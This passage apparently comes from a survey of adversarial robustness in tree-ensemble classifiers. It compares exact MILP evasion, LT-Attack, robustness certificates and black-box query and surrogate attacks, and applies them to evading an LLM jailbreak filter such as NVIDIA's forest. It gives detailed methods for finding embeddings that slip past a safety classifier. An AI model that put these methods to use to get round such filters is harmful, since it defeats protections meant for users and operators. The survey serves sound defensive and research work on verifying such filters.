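An NP-completeness proof shows that some tree ensembles are very hard to analyse, but not that a forest trained on prompts is one of them. That would not be enough for cryptographers, who rely on problems they believe are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. The ensembles in the proof encode arbitrary logic puzzles, whereas trained trees reflect patterns in data, and training is not designed to make them hard for a solver.

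People routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems. Naik and colleagues point out that solvers for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, often handle millions of variables. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) uses a MILP to find the input that gives a trained ensemble its highest output, such as the drug compound with the best predicted effect. Finding this input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, but the MILP found the exact optimum for small and medium-sized models within minutes. For large models with thousands of features, it reached the optimum or came close within two hours.

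In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a search that resembles evasion even more closely. They look for places where a model's output jumps and then jumps back as a single feature rises slightly. They prove that finding such places is NP-complete for trees only four tests deep. Even so, their MILP, modelled on the one by Kantchelian and colleagues, solved most cases within about an hour and a half, on models with up to 1,000 trees, eight tests deep, and hundreds of features.

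According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification is generally possible for decision trees, despite the computation it requires, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. An attacker who has the trees therefore has a realistic chance of finding the smallest change that evades the filter.

Some trained models are too hard for the solver. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened one of their models by adding evading inputs to its training data, and the solver could not find that model's exact evasion distances in a full day. NVIDIA's jailbreak forest may also be too large. It could have up to 1.4 million leaves, over five times the maximum for the largest models that Chandra and colleagues describe. The bound of nᴷ leaf combinations does not help, because it is about 10⁴¹⁵ for 100 trees with 14,000 leaves each.

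Even then, the attacker is in a better position than the defender. The attacker needs only a small enough change, not the smallest one, and can stop the solver as soon as it finds one. If the solver runs out of time, the best input found so far may still work. The attacker can also switch to another prompt. To show that the filter is robust, a defender must prove for each prompt that no evading input exists nearby, and this proof is the part that can take exponentially long.

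### Handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used their method to compare tree ensembles with other classifiers. Each classifier had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel's brightness is a feature between 0 and 1. They used 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing.

They trained a boosted model with 1,000 trees and a random forest with 80. The other classifiers were:

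- two linear models, which give each pixel a fixed weight;
- an ensemble of linear classifiers, with thirty for each digit, which goes by the highest score on each side;
- a neural network with three hidden layers;
- a kernel model, a support vector machine that classifies an image by its similarity to stored training examples.

The boosted trees misclassified five test images (0.25 per cent) and the forest misclassified four (0.20 per cent). The linear models misclassified about 30 (about 1.5 per cent), and the remaining models were about as accurate as the trees. Kantchelian and colleagues then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the nearest evading image for each model under each of the four distances.

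The two tree ensembles were the least robust models on every distance measure. In the early draft, which tested boosted trees but no forest, changing eight of the 784 pixels was enough to evade the boosted model on the median image. Evading the ensemble of linear classifiers took about 15 pixel changes. The simple linear models were harder to evade than the trees even though they made at least six times as many errors, so high accuracy on ordinary images did not imply robustness.

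The solver could find exact distances for the trees, the linear models and the ensemble of linear classifiers. Kantchelian and colleagues had no comparable method for the neural network or the kernel model, so they used searches that may miss the nearest evading image. The distances for these two models are therefore upper bounds, and the models may be easier to evade than they appear. The kernel model looked the most robust of all, but that ranking depends on one particular search having failed to find closer evading images. The trees were less robust than the linear models and their ensemble, and this comparison uses only exact distances.

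Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test images, which makes all the error rates slightly too low. The gap between error rates of 0.20 and 0.25 per cent is a single test image. The researchers did not choose the settings for robustness, so the comparison shows how these models behave with ordinary training. They also describe adversarial boosting, a training method intended to make trees harder to evade.

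It is less certain why the trees did so badly. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a linear model trained to use few pixels was much easier to evade than one that spread its weight over many, because a small change to a heavily weighted pixel changes the score a lot. Trees may have a similar problem, since each test depends on a single pixel. Ordinary training also doesn't account for how close a threshold is to the data. Brightness has 256 levels, so a threshold midway between two neighbouring levels is only 0.002 from either. If many of the trees' thresholds are that close to an image's own values, a barely visible change can alter the results of all those tests at once.

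### The result on other data

Results from one pair of digits are too narrow to show that trees are fragile in general. Chen and colleagues used the same MILP to measure evasion distances for ordinary boosted trees on a wider range of data. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and averaged the L-infinity distance over 500 inputs, or over 50 where the solver was slow.

| Dataset | Mean L-infinity evasion distance |
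|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.210 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.057 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.049 |
| ijcnn1 (competition data) | 0.030 |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.014 |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.011 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0028 |
| Web spam | 0.00076 |

The distance for breast cancer is about 280 times the distance for web spam. The distance depends on the task even for the same kind of image. An attacker has to change pixels by about 15 brightness levels to turn a 2 into a 6 or the reverse, but by only about three when any wrong digit will do. The models also have different numbers of trees, so the data don't account for all of this variation. Chen and colleagues found that trees can be very easy to evade on some data, but they measured no linear or neural models, so their results don't show whether another kind of classifier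 would have done better.

The exact method can also produce a result favourable to the defender, as Zaro (2026) found for network-intrusion detectors whose attackers could change only some of the features. The MILP's result depends partly on which changes the attacker is allowed to make, and in the digits experiment every pixel could take any value from black to white.

Neither Kantchelian and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested text embeddings, and their distances don't carry over directly. A change of 0.057 per feature, the average for 2s and 6s, would be larger than most of the numbers in a 768-number embedding scaled to length 1. So a filter on embeddings could have a much smaller evasion distance than the digit classifier and still be harder to evade in relative terms. Its robustness depends on how far its thresholds lie from the embeddings of real prompts, compared with how much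 those embeddings normally vary. Anyone with a MILP solver can attempt that calculation for NVIDIA's jailbreak filter.

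## Faster attacks and certificates of robustness

The MILP solver took an average of 52 minutes per input to find the exact evasion distance for a boosted model trained on the HIGGS particle-physics data. When the exact distance takes too long to compute, researchers use attacks to find an upper bound and certificates to find a lower bound. For example, if an attack finds an evading input 0.03 away and a certificate proves that none lies within 0.01, the evasion distance is between 0.01 and 0.03. A failed attack doesn't prove that no evading input exists, and a failed certificate doesn't prove that one does.

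### LT-Attack

A tree ensemble's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) introduces LT-Attack, which uses this to search for adversarial inputs without gradients. It represents an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the input reaches. The attack needs white-box access to read the trees.

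LT-Attack starts from any input that evades the filter, however far it is from the original. It then takes every tuple that differs from the current one in a single leaf and discards those that no input can produce or that the filter would block. Each remaining tuple corresponds to a box in the feature space, and the point in that box nearest to the original input is easy to compute. LT-Attack moves to the tuple with the nearest such point and repeats until no single-leaf change brings it closer to the original.

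For example, in the three-tree filter from the previous section, the blocked prompt is at a = 0.60, b = 0.45. Tree 1 flips to −1 if a is below 0.50, tree 2 if b is below 0.40, and tree 3 if a is below 0.58 and b is below 0.30. Suppose the search starts at a = 0.40, b = 0.20, where all three trees give −1. The point in that box closest to the prompt is just below a = 0.50, b = 0.30, at an L-infinity distance of 0.15. Flipping tree 1 back to +1 leaves the distance at 0.15, because b must stay below 0.30. Flipping tree 3 back instead lets b rise to just under 0.40 and cuts the distance to 0.10. LT-Attack makes that change and stops at 0.10, which is the exact minimum.

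The search can get stuck if it starts elsewhere. If it begins with a between 0.50 and 0.58 and b below 0.30, it stops at 0.15, because reaching the better box requires changing trees 1 and 3 at once. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running the search from 20 random starting points and adding random nudges when it gets stuck.

The method is fast because it can ignore most of the trees at each step. Only a tree whose threshold stops the current point from moving closer can lead to an improvement. On MNIST, the search took about 159 steps, with about 368 tuples to consider at each. Each step took about as much computation as running the model once.

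Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler searches. Moving one feature at a time past its nearest threshold gave an average L2 distance of 0.229 on MNIST, compared with 0.108 for LT-Attack without the random nudges. Trying every leaf of every tree gave 0.081 but took 23 times as long.

They compared the full version of LT-Attack with the exact solver on boosted trees, measuring L-infinity distance:

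| Dataset | LT-Attack: distance | LT-Attack: time | Exact: distance | Exact: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.097 | 0.22 s | 0.065 | 29 s |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.014 | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.028 | 0.37 s | 0.013 | 15 min |
| Web spam | 0.001 | 0.05 s | 0.0008 | 28 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.032 | 0.04 s | 0.028 | 10 min |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 0.004 | 52 min |

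LT-Attack's distances are averages over 500 inputs. Where the solver took minutes per input, the exact distances are averages over only 50, so the ratios between the two are approximate. LT-Attack did worst on the images, where its changes were 1.5 to 2.2 times the minimum. A defender who relied on it alone would overestimate the robustness of the MNIST model by a factor of two. The larger change would matter little to an attacker, since 0.029 is about seven of a pixel's 256 brightness levels. LT-Attack found smaller changes on MNIST than the query-only attacks in the same comparison.

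Random forests were easier for both methods. On six of the nine forests tested, LT-Attack's average L2 distance matched the exact one to three decimal places, and on the other three it was 3 to 7 per cent higher. The exact solver took at most 72 seconds per input on every forest, under both L2 and L-infinity. These forests had up to 1,000 trees but were at most eight tests deep. NVIDIA's jailbreak forest can be 20 deep, so the solver could take much longer on it.

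The forests were also somewhat harder to evade than the boosted trees. Their average exact L-infinity distance was larger on seven of the nine datasets, although the averages for the two model types cover different numbers of inputs. On MNIST the forest was easier to evade, with a distance of 0.009 compared with 0.014 for the boosted trees.

### Adding up the worst leaves

The simplest certificate looks at each tree separately. Andriushchenko and Hein describe it in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), where they also use it to train more robust models. For each tree, the defender finds the lowest value among the leaves that an attacker could reach within the limit, then adds up these values. The ensemble's score can't fall below that total:

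lowest possible score ≥ (lowest reachable value in tree 1) + … + (lowest reachable value in tree M)

If the total is above the blocking threshold, no change within the limit evades the filter. Otherwise, such a change may or may not exist. The calculation requires only one pass through each tree's leaves.

In the three-tree filter, an L-infinity limit of 0.08 lets the attacker choose a between 0.52 and 0.68 and b between 0.37 and 0.53. Trees 1 and 3 stay at +1, because a can't fall below 0.50 and b can't fall below 0.30. Tree 2 can drop to −1, but the total is still at least +1, so the filter blocks every input within 0.08 of the prompt. This certificate holds for any limit up to 0.10, the exact evasion distance.

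The certificate is less accurate for L1. Flipping tree 1 requires a change of 0.10 and flipping tree 2 requires 0.05, so flipping both takes 0.15. The certificate checks each tree as if the attacker could use the whole limit on that tree alone, so it cannot certify robustness for any limit above 0.10, even though evasion takes 0.15.

The per-tree bound can also fail to certify a robust input because the attacker can't reach every tree's worst leaf at once. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees, where a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can move it by up to 2. One tree is wrong if the value falls to 10 or below, another is wrong if it rises above 12, and the third has its threshold at 17, which is out of reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the majority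 vote is always right. But if a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the worst cases for each tree add up to −1, and the certificate fails.

### Checking which leaves are compatible

Chen and colleagues, who also gave the fast method for single trees, tighten the bound by checking which leaves an input can reach together. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and leaves in different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. They draw a graph with a point for every leaf within the attacker's reach and a line between every compatible pair. An input can reach a set of leaves, one per tree, exactly when the set is a clique, meaning that a line connects every pair in it.

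This works because if every pair in a set of boxes with sides parallel to the axes overlaps, some point lies in all of them. Three circles, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. The region within an L-infinity limit is also such a box, so the property still holds when the attacker's limit is included. Finding the attacker's best option then means finding the clique with the lowest total score.

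Listing every clique can take exponential time. Chen and colleagues prove that for K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ, so the problem is manageable with few trees or few features. For 100 trees of 14,000 leaves each over a 768-number embedding, both bounds are too large to help, at about 10⁴¹⁵ for nᴷ and 10⁴⁹⁵¹ for (2Kn)ᵈ.

For large ensembles, they therefore check compatibility only within small groups of trees. They list the cliques in each group, treat each clique as a leaf of one larger tree, and add up the groups' lowest scores. In the example with thresholds at 10 and 12, merging the first two trees shows that they can't both be wrong. This raises their lowest joint score from −2 to 0 and the total to +1, so the certificate succeeds. Merging more trees tightens the bound but takes longer, and the defender can stop at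 any point and still have a valid bound. Veritas, the tool from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), builds on the same graph.

Chen and colleagues trained a 200-tree MNIST model to resist evasion and proved that it correctly classified 78 per cent of test images under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. The proof took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

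Zhang and colleagues computed the same kind of certificate for their ordinary boosted models. Under L-infinity, the certified distance was between 75 and 99 per cent of the exact distance on seven of the nine datasets, about half on HIGGS and a quarter on web spam. For the ten-digit MNIST model, the certificate gave a lower bound of 0.011 in 9.4 seconds, and LT-Attack gave an upper bound of 0.029. Together they took under ten seconds to bracket the exact distance of 0.014, which took more than six minutes to compute.

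The bracket is much wider under the other distances, as the results for telling 2s from 6s show:

| Distance | Certified | Exact | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| L2 | 0.058 | 0.183 | 0.245 |
| L1 | 0.057 | 0.568 | 0.783 |

The certified distance hardly changes while the exact distance grows almost ninefold. This is probably because, as in the three-tree example, the certificate allows the attacker to use the whole L1 or L2 limit again on each group of trees. A low certified distance under L1 or L2 may therefore be due more to the certification method than to a weakness in the model.

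### Ensembles designed for easy checking

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to check. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread for a limit k on the attacker's changes if different trees' thresholds on the same feature are always more than 2k apart. A feature's value can't be within k of thresholds from two different trees, so the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and don't interfere with one another.

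The example with thresholds at 10 and 12 fails this test for k = 2, because the thresholds would have to be more than 4 apart. The three-tree filter is large-spread only for limits below 0.04, because the thresholds on a in trees 1 and 3 are 0.08 apart.

The 2023 paper covers ensembles that classify by majority vote of their trees. To check one, the defender computes the smallest input change that fools each tree, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and adds up the smallest changes until they cover a majority of the trees. The ensemble is robust if the total exceeds the attacker's limit. The check takes polynomial time for every distance measure, and a single pass through the trees takes most of that time.

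Boosted trees are harder to handle because they output scores instead of labels. An attacker might prefer to combine a small change that has little effect on one tree's score with a larger change that has a big effect on another's. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that L-infinity checking still takes only linear time. The attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at once, so the per-tree bound is exact. Under L0, L1 and L2, the changes for all the trees share one limit, which brings back the knapsack problem and makes checking NP-hard. The paper's method for these distances is still fast when the sizes of the changes are small whole numbers or the defender rounds them.

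To train such models, they changed the boosting library LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. On three datasets, accuracy under L-infinity did not fall, to two decimal places. Under L0 and L1, it fell by at most 0.03, and the largest drop was on web spam, from 0.99 to 0.96. The majority-vote version, which prunes an ordinary ensemble after training, also lost some accuracy.

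Checking 500 web-spam inputs on a large-spread ensemble at the largest L-infinity limit took 4 seconds, while an existing exact tool took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, the existing tool was as fast or faster. The large-spread models were also often more robust: 96 per cent of MNIST test images withstood any change to three pixels, compared with at most 65 per cent for the ordinary model. Exceptions included Fashion-MNIST under the largest L1 limit, where the figure was 66 per cent for the large-spread model and 72 per cent for the ordinary one.

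These results cover images and web spam, not text embeddings. The rule could be restrictive for embeddings. If a feature's values lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the limit is 0.01, at most ten trees can use that feature. NVIDIA's forest has 100 trees, each with up to thousands of tests, so it almost certainly breaks the rule at this limit. The rule is even stricter under L0, where only one tree may use each feature because the attacker can change a feature by any amount.

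### Sensitivity and glitches

Evasion distance is specific to one input, so a defender has to measure it again for every prompt. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead studies whether any two inputs, anywhere in the input space, differ only in a chosen set of features but receive different labels. If such a pair exists, the model is sensitive to those features. For a filter, this analysis would show whether changing a few of the embedding's numbers can turn a block into a pass.

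*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that this question is NP-hard even if each tree contains a single test. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Each number gets its own feature and a tree that outputs the number if it is chosen and 0 otherwise. The total score is the sum of the chosen numbers minus the target, and one further feature either subtracts or adds half a point. Changing that feature flips the decision only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly the target.

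Despite this result, their improved MILP handled ensembles of up to 800 trees, each eight tests deep. It also addresses a weakness of earlier searches, which often returned inputs unlike any real data. In one MNIST example, an unrestricted search produced two shapeless blobs, one classified as a 3 and the other as an 8. When Varshney and colleagues kept the search close to the training data, it found a recognisable 3 that was classified as an 8 after changes to 20 pixels. A similar restriction would be useful for embeddings, since an attacker can't use a point that no text produces.

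Naik and colleagues estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive. Their tool, XCount, is designed to give an estimate within 10 per cent of the true count at least 90 per cent of the time. With half an hour per problem, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, while the next best tool solved 721. Counting sensitive regions is therefore feasible only on much smaller models than those where a single example can be found.

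Chandra and colleagues search for glitches, where a model's output jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises, and they found them in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again within a tiny range of a feature that normally indicates malignancy. Three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly. In a safety filter, a glitch could be a narrow band of embeddings that the filter passes, with blocked embeddings on either side.

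Their experiments also show that a short evasion distance doesn't always indicate a fault. They searched the space around 2,200 test inputs from the ijcnn1 data and found 258 cases where a tiny change altered the decision. In 35 of these, training examples with different labels lay equally close together, so the change was to be expected. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, which suggests a real fault. The remaining 86 had too little training data nearby to tell.

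### Compared with neural networks

Audits like these are harder in practice for large neural networks, although finding the smallest evading change is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and common neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein note that the time for an exact search of a neural network grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. For tree ensembles with hundreds of features, a defender can often get useful upper and lower bounds on the smallest evading L-infinity change in seconds, and sometimes its exact size in minutes.

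This is an advantage of tree-based filters, but a certificate for the trees doesn't limit how far a change of wording can move the embedding. Attackers benefit too, since they can run LT-Attack on public trees such as NVIDIA's just as easily as defenders can.

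## Why a missing gradient does not stop an attacker

LT-Attack and the exact solver read the thresholds and leaf values directly from the trees, so they don't need a gradient. Attackers who can't see the trees have to query the filter and learn from its answers. They couldn't compute a neural network's gradient either, because that also requires access to the model. The missing gradient therefore deprives only white-box attackers of a method, and they have better ones for trees anyway. Black-box attackers' success depends on how well query-based search works on a score that changes in steps.

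### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look robust because gradient attacks get no useful signal, even though inputs that evade the model still exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which examined nine image-classifier defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, using only changes small enough that each defence was supposed to withstand them. Four of the seven were left with zero accuracy.

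Some of these defences contained a step with no usable gradient, as a tree ensemble does. To attack them, Athalye and colleagues ran the real model forwards but replaced that step with a similar, smooth function when computing gradients. The resulting directions were slightly wrong, but good enough to find evading inputs over many small changes. The defences had made these inputs harder to find, but the inputs were no further from the originals than before.

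*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a strong sign of gradient masking: black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, even though a white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. Tree ensembles show this sign whenever the white-box attack is gradient-based, because that attack returns the input unchanged while query-based attacks find inputs that evade the filter. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs, such as random guessing succeeding where a gradient attack fails. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that researchers wrongly treat the five signs as a conclusive test. With trees, a defender can often avoid this problem by computing the evasion distance exactly.

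A missing gradient isn't evidence of weakness either. All ordinary tree ensembles lack one, including those whose evasion distances are large.

### What the steps cost an attacker

Trees do make some searches harder. An attacker who can't run a backward pass through a neural network can still estimate its gradient by changing each feature slightly and watching the score. On a tree ensemble, most of these small changes don't affect the score, so the attacker has to make larger ones without knowing how large they should be or which features should change together.

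In the three-tree filter from the earlier sections, tree 1 flips from +1 to −1 if a is below 0.50, tree 2 if b is below 0.40, and tree 3 if a is below 0.58 and b is below 0.30. The blocked prompt has a = 0.60 and b = 0.45. If the attacker lowers both features by 0.04, the score stays at 3, even though a is now below tree 3's threshold of 0.58 and the attacker is almost halfway to evading the filter.

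### Searching with scores

If the filter returns a score, the attacker can make random changes and keep those that lower the score. Lowering b by 0.06 flips tree 2 and reduces the score to 1. The filter still blocks the prompt, but the attacker sees that the score fell and keeps the change. Lowering a by 0.11 then flips tree 1, and the prompt passes with a score of −1.

Andriushchenko and Hein use this idea in their cube attack, which searches for evading inputs within an L-infinity limit. In each round, the attack picks a random set of features, by default about half of them, and moves each to the top or bottom of its permitted range. It keeps the new input only if the score moves closer to evasion. These moves are as large as the limit allows, so they cross thresholds that small changes would not reach.

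The attack tries only the extremes of each feature's range and could miss an evading region in between. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this unlikely when the limit is small. For many of their models, the error rate under the attack exactly equalled the upper bound from their certificate, so the attack had found every evading input that the certificate had not ruled out. They designed the attack to generate evading inputs quickly for training, not to save queries.

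### Searching with yes/no answers

A filter that answers only yes or no helps the attacker much less. Lowering b by 0.06 leaves the prompt blocked, so the attacker can't tell that the change brought it closer to passing.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, get round this by measuring a distance instead. The attacker picks a direction and finds how far the input must move in it before the filter's answer changes. If x is the original input and θ is a direction of length 1, this distance is

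g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the filter passes x + λθ.

The filter answers only yes or no, but g(θ) is a real number that usually changes gradually as the direction θ changes. The attacker can therefore search for the direction that minimizes it.

Bisection measures g(θ). Suppose the attacker lowers a and b by equal amounts and knows that lowering both by 0.24 gets the prompt through. The attacker then tries 0.12, which works, 0.06 and 0.09, which fail, and 0.105, which works. After these four queries, the boundary lies between 0.09 and 0.105. Its true position is 0.10, an L2 distance of 0.141.

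Next, the attacker turns the direction slightly, measures the distance to the boundary again, and uses the difference to decide which way to turn. Each measurement needs its own bisection, so the queries add up. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer queries by checking only whether a new direction is better, which takes one query. The attacker tests the new direction at the old distance, and if the filter lets that point through, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

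For example, the attacker might try a direction that lowers a twice as much as b. At the old distance of 0.141, this gives a = 0.474 and b = 0.387. The filter passes that point, so the new direction is better. A full bisection along it gives a distance of 0.112, the exact L2 minimum for this filter. Sign-OPT tries many random changes of direction and combines the results into one move. On neural networks, it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks of this kind.

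*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) works at the filter's decision boundary. It first bisects between the original input and one that passes to find a point that only just passes, then sends the filter about 100 slightly altered copies of that point. It averages the changes, counting those that don't pass as negative, to get a direction that leads further into the passing region. The attack takes a step in that direction, bisects back towards the original input, and repeats with more copies each time.

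Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both start from an input that already passes the filter and then move it closer to the original. They have an evading input whenever they stop, so the useful measure of their success is how close that input is to the original.

### Results on tree ensembles

Zhang and colleagues ran all three attacks on boosted trees and compared the results with the exact minimum distance. The cube attack used scores, and the other two used only yes/no answers. The table gives each attack's average L-infinity change as a multiple of that minimum.

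| Dataset | Features | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 10 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Web spam | 254 | 3.8 | 29 | 16 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 12 |
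| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 13.9 |

As with LT-Attack, the ratios are approximate for datasets where the exact solver was slow, but the number of features appears to matter. No attack needed more than about three times the minimum change on datasets with 54 features or fewer, while the attacks that used only yes/no answers needed between 4 and 29 times the minimum on those with 254 or more. An embedding of 768 numbers is closer to the second group, although the comparison did not include one.

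For the ten-digit MNIST model, the exact minimum change that causes an error is about four brightness levels out of 256. The cube attack, which uses the model's scores but not its trees, needed about 14 levels. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which use neither, needed about 30 and 50. Hiding the trees thus led to larger changes, and hiding the scores too made them larger still. But anyone who obtained the trees could still find the evading inputs four levels away.

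Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a smaller gap. In their work on robust decision trees, they attacked 200-tree models with the method of Cheng, Le and colleagues and described the changes as comparable in size to the exact ones. To a human eye, the altered images seemed to have faint noise. The difference between the reported gaps could come from the attack's settings or the models.

Hidden trees were also no harder to evade than hidden neural networks. Cheng, Le and colleagues evaded an MNIST neural network with an average L2 change of 1.05, using about 50,000 queries, and boosted trees with a change of 0.55, using about 32,000. The HopSkipJump attack needed changes of similar size on both types of model. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median L2 change of 1.48 on an MNIST neural network after 20,000 queries, and Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.45 on boosted trees.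 These experiments used different models and images, so small differences mean little.

Hiding the model made much more difference for the trees, though. In Cheng, Le and colleagues' best result on the neural network, the change to the input was only 2 per cent larger than a strong white-box attack needed. On Zhang and colleagues' boosted trees, HopSkipJump's average L2 change was 34 times the exact minimum of 0.043. Hiding these trees made them roughly as hard to attack as an ordinary neural network, but that advantage would disappear if the trees leaked.

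### Results on random forests

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also tested HopSkipJump on a random forest, using only its yes/no answers. They first converted every pixel to black or white, which made the classifier even less smooth. With the cut-off at a brightness of 0.1, the forest was 96 per cent accurate on ordinary images. After 1,000 queries per image, about 96 per cent of the evading images were within an L2 distance of 3 of the originals.

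Converting the pixels to black and white at a cut-off of 0.5 made the attack harder. Over 91 per cent of MNIST pixels are either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so flipping one of them requires a change of at least 0.4. The attack needed 3,000 queries to bring the median L2 change down to 3, and 25,000 to reach that level for 99 per cent of images. That is a sizeable change, enough to move 56 pixels by 0.4 each. Both versions used the same kind of forest, so the extra resistance came from the conversion.

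An attacker who can see scores may do better against forests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nine forests, the cube attack's average L-infinity change was at most 2.4 times the exact minimum, and on four of the forests it was within 25 per cent of the minimum. NVIDIA's jailbreak forest also returns scores.

### Why these searches stall

The proofs that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump converge assume a smooth boundary, but the boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat walls that meet at right angles. If an attacker sends slightly altered copies of a typical point on a wall, the filter's answers depend only on whether one feature moved up or down, so they give no information about the embedding's other 767 features. Larger alterations reach more walls, but then the answers mix the effects of many thresholds.

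A search that accepts only improvements can also get stuck at a corner of the boundary. In the three-tree filter, suppose the search has reached the corner just below a = 0.58 and b = 0.30, at an L2 distance of 0.151 from the blocked prompt. A better corner lies just below a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, at a distance of 0.112. To get there along the boundary, the search would have to lower a to 0.50 before raising b. It rejects that first step, which increases the distance to 0.180.

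Zhang and colleagues give a similar example to explain why attacks that follow the boundary do poorly on trees. LT-Attack avoids some of these traps by moving directly from one box to another, whatever lies between them. The yes/no attacks also need many queries for each move. Sign-OPT uses 200 per round, and HopSkipJump uses 100 to 632. If HopSkipJump runs for 40 rounds, as the figure of 632 suggests, it needs about 17,000 queries for its altered copies alone.

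More queries don't always help. When Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked boosted trees, they reported the average L2 change at three stages:

| HIGGS: queries | HIGGS: change | MNIST: queries | MNIST: change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

Seven times as many queries halved the change on HIGGS, which has 28 features. On MNIST, which has 784 features, six times as many queries reduced it by only a tenth, and almost all of that reduction came early. Restarting from a different passing input can help a stalled search make progress, but each restart takes as many queries as the first attempt.

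### Surrogate models

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a surrogate model and using it to plan the attack. The surrogate can be a smooth model with useful gradients, even if the target is a tree.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested how often images altered to fool one kind of model trained on MNIST also fool another. A single decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying 47 to 89 per cent of the altered images, depending on the model they were made for. Images made for logistic regression, a simple linear model, fooled the tree 87 per cent of the time. A neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying 1 to 38 per cent.

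These rates probably overstate the danger for a tree ensemble. The changes were large, at 0.25 per pixel for images made with logistic regression or the neural network. That is about 18 times the exact evasion distance of Zhang and colleagues' ten-digit boosted model, so some of the images might have fooled a fragile tree by chance. Papernot and colleagues also didn't test random forests or boosted trees. The most similar system they tested combined the votes of five different models, including one decision tree, and misclassified up to 44 per cent of the images.

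In a second experiment, they attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how the classifiers worked. They used 800 queries to label training data for a logistic regression surrogate, then sent the classifiers images that evaded it. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96 per cent of them and Google's 89 per cent. An attack like this needs far fewer queries than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump and can reuse the surrogate for any number of inputs. But Cheng, Le and colleagues point out that attacks through a surrogate usually need larger changes and succeed less often.

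How well such an attack works depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that an attacker who trains the surrogate only on their own data relies partly on luck, while one who trains it on the target's answers can improve the odds by collecting more answers. Papernot and colleagues' surrogates agreed with several kinds of target on more than 80 per cent of inputs, but decision trees were not among the targets they listed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) does include trees among the models that a neural network or logistic regression can imitate effectively.

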